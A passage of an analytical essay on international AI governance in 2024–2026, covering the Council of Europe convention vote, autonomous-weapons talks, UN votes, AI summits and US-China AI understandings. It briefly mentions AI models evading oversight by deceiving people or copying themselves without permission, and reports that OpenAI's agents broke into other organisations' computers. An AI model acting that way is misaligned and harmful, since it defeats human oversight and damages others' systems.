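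Council of Europe treaties can survive a change of party in Washington. American officials helped write the Council's cybercrime convention, mostly under Bill Clinton. The Bush administration signed it in 2001, and a Republican Senate approved it in 2006. But a new president had much more reason to keep that treaty than the AI convention, because the cybercrime treaty helped American prosecutors get evidence from abroad, whereas the AI convention would mainly restrain the American government.

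### The vote in the European Parliament

The EU could not ratify the convention without the consent of the European Parliament, whose members can only accept or reject a treaty in a consent vote. On 11 March 2026 they accepted it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) gives the figures by political group.

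| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 42 | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 47 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 116 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Renew Europe | 69 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| European People's Party | 164 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 3 | 11 | 63 | 4% |
| Patriots for Europe | 0 | 56 | 7 | 0% |
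| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Members without a group | 14 | 9 | 3 | 54% |

The groups from The Left to the European People's Party cast 438 votes for the convention and none against it, while the groups to their right cast three for it. The Parliament had not divided so clearly along these lines over the AI Act or the later delay to its duties. In 2024, most members to the right of the European People's Party had voted for the AI Act.

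The cost of the rules can't explain the radical right's opposition, because the convention adds almost nothing to what the AI Act already requires of European companies. Many radical-right parties campaign against the European Court of Human Rights, a Council of Europe institution that has blocked some deportations. They likely saw a treaty on human rights, equality and the rule of law from the same organisation in the same way. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the way Colorado's Republicans opposed an AI bill that its sponsors presented as a matter of race.

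Members on both sides seem to have voted more on what the convention stood for than on its details. The Left, for example, had opposed the AI Act, apparently because of its exceptions for the police, but backed the convention even though it lets governments exempt national security altogether.

Governing, or supporting a government, may have softened opposition in some parties but not in others, and it didn't turn them into supporters. Sweden's three votes against must have come from the Sweden Democrats, since no other Swedish party sits in a group that cast any. Three months later the party, which was keeping the Swedish government in office, backed the deal on delaying the AI Act. Most of Italy's 22 abstentions probably came from Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. ANO, which leads the Czech government, probably accounted for most of the Patriots' seven abstentions, while its allies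 voted no.

Two years earlier, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had approved the draft unanimously. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reports that the Assembly regretted the different treatment of public authorities and companies. The Assembly was only giving an opinion, and a unanimous vote there doesn't mean every party took part. Still, one would expect this contrast if the subject became more partisan once a vote had legal consequences.

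### The weapons talks and their consensus rule

The person who activates a lethal autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone whose remote pilot chooses the targets is not a lethal autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, though AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

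Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries and ban blinding lasers, and campaigners want to add one on autonomous weapons. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

States met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

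The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a two-year mandate. A group of government experts will write an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open". NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays the Associated Press, describes the goal as a possible accord by 2028. Governments therefore agreed to have rules written but postponed deciding whether they would be binding.

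Before the conference, the expert group had reached consensus on what such an instrument might contain. Because of the consensus rule, neither the American nor the Russian delegation can have blocked that text. The United States therefore seems to have objected mainly to being bound.

The consensus rule also makes the talks a poor test of party politics in any one country. Russia's persistent procedural objections forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). If Kamala Harris had won in 2024 and sent a delegation in favour of a treaty, Russia could still have blocked the treaty alone.

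### Votes before and after a change of party

The General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority and records each country's vote. It has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions aren't binding, so governments risk little by supporting them. The table shows those votes beside each country's record on the Council of Europe convention.

| Country | Change of governing party | Council of Europe convention | General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons, 2023–2025 |
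|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democrats to Republicans, January 2025 | Signed under Biden, not ratified | For in 2023 and 2024, against in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024 | Negotiated by Conservatives, signed by Labour, not ratified | For every year |
| Germany | Social Democrats to Christian Democrats, May 2025 | Covered by the EU's signature and ratification | For every year |
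| Australia | Liberal-National coalition to Labor, May 2022 | Took part as an observer, has not signed | For every year |

Australia provides little evidence about the effect of a change of party, because Labor was already in office for the first vote. In Britain and Germany the governing party changed, and the vote stayed the same. Only the United States changed its vote, in the first year of a new president from the other party.

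One possible reason for the American switch is that the resolution's text changed. The 2023 version mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 version added a round of consultations in New York. The 2025 version pressed the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. A government could support the first two and oppose the third without changing its mind. But Britain, Germany and Australia, close American allies that also have armed forces to protect, voted for all three.

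The change of president is the best explanation of the 2025 vote. The war in Ukraine had made autonomous drones look more useful and given armies everywhere more reason to keep their options open, but that was already true in December 2024, when Biden's delegation voted yes and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no. The 2025 vote also fits the Trump administration's general hostility to UN bodies, and the administration left 31 of them a few weeks later.

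The change of president has had much less effect on the US position on the treaty itself. Trump's first administration opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and so did Biden's, which instead promoted a non-binding declaration on military uses of AI. Trump's second administration has also opposed a binding agreement in Geneva. Democrats were friendlier to the talks but no more willing to accept a binding agreement. Public opinion does little to explain this opposition, since most voters in both parties said in a University of Maryland survey that they would support a ban.

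Landmines followed a similar course. When the Geneva talks failed to produce a ban, supporters negotiated one elsewhere and finished it in 1997. No American president of either party has joined it. Barack Obama restricted the use of mines outside the Korean peninsula, Trump lifted the restriction and Biden restored it. The president's party made a real difference to what American forces could do, but other countries could not hold the United States to the ban under either party.

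Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could also leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty without the countries that object. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross. A treaty without the objectors would have a stronger text, but it would leave out the armies whose weapons worry supporters most. If supporters wait for the Geneva group instead, its two-year mandate will end before Trump's term does, so his officials will decide whether the United States accepts a binding result.

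## Summits, United Nations votes and the US-China dialogue

Governments can't agree in Geneva on binding rules for weapons, but they have found it much easier to agree on non-binding texts on AI. Since 2023 they have done so at four summits and several times in the UN General Assembly. These texts commit governments to almost nothing, so a government of any party should be willing to support them. Most were, so the refusals are worth examining.

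### Four summits

| Summit | In office in Britain and the US | What governments agreed about severe harm | Signatories | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Conservatives, Democrats | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Conservatives, Democrats | They would work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks are severe | 27 countries and the EU | China |
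| Paris, February 2025 | Labour, Republicans | AI should be safe, among many other qualities | About 60 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Labour, Republicans | Secure and trustworthy AI matters, and voluntary projects can help | More than 80 | No leading AI power |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that the most serious harm from AI could be deliberate or accidental, and that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together but did not commit to regulating them.

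Britain and South Korea ran the second summit, in Seoul, which went furthest on safety. Ministers gave examples of severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Separately, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. China's government took part in the summit but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

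At the Paris summit, Emmanuel Macron's government shifted the focus to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Most of the summit's statement dealt with access for poorer countries, energy use, jobs and the concentration of the market in a few companies. India, which hosted the fourth summit, put even more emphasis on spreading AI's benefits, and its declaration relied on voluntary projects.

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the safety content shrank. The host sets the agenda, and France and India wanted to talk about other things, so the change doesn't show that governments stopped worrying about safety. But the 2026 declaration is poor evidence of agreement on AI safety policy, even though more governments signed it than any of the others.

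### Britain's refusal in Paris

Party does not reliably explain governments' positions on AI safety. Labour won Britain's July 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for frontier developers, but seven months later its ministers refused to sign a non-binding international statement that France, China and India had all accepted.

A government spokesman said, fairly, that the Paris statement wasn't practical enough about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. A Conservative minister might have said much the same, since Sunak had built the Bletchley summit around severe risks and the Paris summit gave them little attention. On this reading, Labour was defending the previous government's agenda, much as it kept that government's safety institute.

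The New Delhi declaration casts doubt on this explanation. It was no more specific about national security than the Paris one, yet Labour's ministers signed it. One difference was that the United States also signed. In February 2025, Keir Starmer was two weeks from his first White House meeting with the new president and had good reasons not to join a statement that the United States had rejected. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Both motives may have played a part, but neither has much to do with Labour being a party of the left.

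Party better explains the American change between Seoul and Paris. Joe Biden's government signed at the first two summits. Donald Trump's vice president, JD Vance, opened his Paris speech by saying he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and he warned European governments against regulating the industry too heavily. Yet a year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The administration could evidently do both because the declaration imposed no obligations.

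China's position on summit declarations has changed even though one party governs it permanently. It signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul, then signed in Paris and New Delhi. Governments change their minds about these texts for many reasons besides elections.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

The General Assembly's record on civilian AI starts with more agreement than the summits had and ends with much less.

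| Date | Text | US president | Result | American position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Biden | Adopted without a vote | Sponsor |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI | Biden | Adopted without a vote | In favour |
| August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Trump | Adopted without a vote | Didn't force a vote |
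| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | Trump | 117–2, 2 abstentions | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on supporting the panel and the dialogue (committee vote) | Trump | 79–57, 42 abstentions | Against |

More than 100 countries co-sponsored the American resolution of 2024, according to Report.az's *ГА ООН приняла первую резолюцию о регулировании искусственного интеллекта*. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, Biden's ambassador, told reporters that the resolution called on developers to release new systems responsibly, and that innovation and regulation complement each other. The United States also supported the Chinese resolution that July. Around the same time, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was demanding that Washington lift proposed sanctions on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The two governments backed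 each other's texts during a serious dispute over AI, which is a good indication that the texts required little of them.

Trump's return to office didn't end this at once. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits and a yearly discussion among governments, and the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The American delegates could have forced a vote on the AI panel but didn't, though on the same day they cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

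Six months later, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which objected to a Russian member. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach", according to AP, and said the United States wouldn't cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about how the UN had chosen the members, two of whom are American. The UN Secretary-General said three organisations had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

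The panel can only write reports, so it is hard to see what authority a country would cede to it. The US vote against it fits the administration's campaign against UN bodies better than any worry about AI. Conservatism in general doesn't explain the vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes under governments of the left, right and centre, and even Argentina, whose president Javier Milei often sides with Trump at the UN, didn't vote no.

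A Democratic president would very probably have voted for the panel. This is one of the clearest effects of party in the international record, but it was limited to one country's vote, and the other 117 governments went ahead anyway.

### The Russian draft

The November 2026 vote involved a different disagreement, though it looked like the earlier one on a larger scale. According to its title, the draft was meant to support the scientific panel and the global dialogue, the two bodies that European governments had voted for or welcomed. Ireland nevertheless spoke against the draft on behalf of the EU.

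Russia wrote the resolution, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. It has 13 points, excludes military uses, and includes a promise to protect human rights throughout an AI system's life (Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*). According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, the sponsors also wanted to keep a handful of companies and countries from monopolising AI and to give developing countries more access to it. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters.

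The opponents gave several reasons. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the Americans said the draft favoured some technologies over others. Ireland said it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov accused Western countries of using tricks to delay decisions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Western delegates most resisted the passages on sharing technology.

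These accounts can't all be complete, and Russia's sponsorship surely mattered too. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have been reluctant to give it diplomatic successes on any subject.

The vote mostly divided rich countries and their allies from much of the developing world, not left from right. Britain, Norway and Australia all have Labour governments, and they opposed the draft together with Trump's United States and Sanae Takaichi's conservative government in Japan. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's left-wing government in Brazil voted for it, as did Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist government in India and China's Communist government. Some countries had practical worries. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part in the next global dialogue, and Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly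 had already given the two bodies.

Argentina's voting since Milei's election in 2023 shows that a change of party can move a country from one bloc to another. Such moves are rare enough that the blocs are fairly stable.

The draft also says next to nothing about the subject on which the Bletchley governments agreed. Countries that voted against it may want testing and incident reporting for frontier models, and so may countries that voted for it. They divided over who gets the technology and who runs the discussion. (EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions where the Russian outlets give 42, but 47 is also its figure for a vote on international trade at the same session, so the Russian figure is probably right.)

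The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). All 193 member states sit in both the committee and the Assembly, so the result seldom changes much between the two votes.

China has also been organising its side outside the UN. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that governments must not use safety as an excuse to deny others technology. A change of party in London or Washington will not settle the grievance of poorer countries that see "AI safety" as a justification for export controls.

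### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. On the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). The White House announced an agreement with China on AI by the end of the next day.

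China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but they had already held AI talks under a Democratic president. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI risks, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 both governments said that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

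The 2026 understandings exist in several forms, and some are much firmer than others.

| Understanding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | White House fact sheet and the Chinese government's account, September |
| A channel for warning each other of AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September |
| AI must stay under human control | Chinese government's account, September |
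| Exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as something he expected |
| Humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes | Bessent's television interview, 20 November |
| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump's remarks to reporters, November |

Even the written parts leave much open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Public statements also don't cover who would answer it or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, acknowledged that it isn't obvious whom to call, because most governments have no AI department (ABP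 Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*).

The item closest to AI safety policy is the exchange of testing methods. Bessent mentioned it in a speech before he left for the November meeting in Shenzhen, the Chinese city that hosted that month's Asia-Pacific summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If that happened, the United States would be exchanging advice with China on a practice that US law doesn't yet require of American companies.

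After Shenzhen, Bessent talked mostly about weapons. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

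The leaders could have put the agreement in writing, since during the same visit Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). The two sides may have agreed on less than Bessent described, or neither may have wanted a legal definition of "major". The wording probably would not cover a drone that picks its own target, which would suit both armies.

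### How Trump came to agree

Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation", a phrase he used again in Shenzhen, is mainly directed at international bodies. Lovelace objected to ceding authority, but a telephone line to Beijing would cede none, and no UN officials would staff it. An administration can therefore consistently reject the scientific panel and accept the dialogue, although it looks odd to trust China with warnings about dangerous models while opposing a report by 40 academics.

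The agreement also places no limits on either country. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defence policy, argues that it should count as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement and wouldn't slow either country down. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Republican and Democratic presidents kept, used and extended it. American officials used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

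Governments can also drop such arrangements easily. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document.

*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes Trump's officials as divided over AI, with Bessent favouring modest, voluntary guardrails. Bessent also ran the talks with China, so the proposal under discussion there reflected his position. This fits Putnam's account of international negotiation, in which one faction in a government can achieve more abroad than it might have at home.

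Outside pressure was also growing. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, and the day before the White House summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted much more than a hotline. He proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to check one another's compliance, and then a global alert system. Trump and Xi agreed to something like the alert system but left out the ban and the compliance checks, which would have required commitments.

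By November, Trump's tone had changed. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". His party had lost both houses of Congress between the two summits. That may have influenced him, but so may two more months of talks with China and of news about AI, and he still said that whoever wins the race wins. His response to a bill from Congress will be better evidence of his views than a remark to a reporter.

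### What Congress made of it

Before the September summit, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). The summit produced a dialogue and a promise of warnings, but no formal agreement or common standard followed.

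Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, praised the summit, mentioned AI among the subjects Bessent and He had discussed, and warned that the United States must keep leading the AI race. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", but he was talking about farm goods and rare-earth minerals, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*.

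A Republican defended talking to Beijing and a Democrat sounded more hawkish, the reverse of what the Fox News poll of voters would suggest. Senators were judging the president as much as the policy. Still, Wyden didn't attack the AI dialogue itself, and Cantwell's letter suggests that Democrats who objected to it would say it does too little.

Some Democrats want far more than any dialogue could provide. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that "it can't wait until 2027". She was reacting to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, not to the news from Shenzhen.

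Members of both parties agree more readily on being tough with China. Republicans Ted Cruz and Katie Britt and Democrats Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley signed a letter urging Trump to press Xi over jailed pastors and religious minorities. Both parties' leaders in the House also want to put chip limits in the defence bill, which could get in the way of a larger AI deal. Roytburg writes that looser chip controls are among the things Xi most wants. Greer said advanced chips weren't part of the September talks, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules further three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If Congress writes the limits into law, Trump or his successor will have less to offer China in exchange for restraint on frontier models, and Democrats who want both the limits and a formal agreement will have made the agreement harder to get.

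Congress could write the spoken understanding on military AI into US law without China's help. In June, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new command for autonomous warfare.
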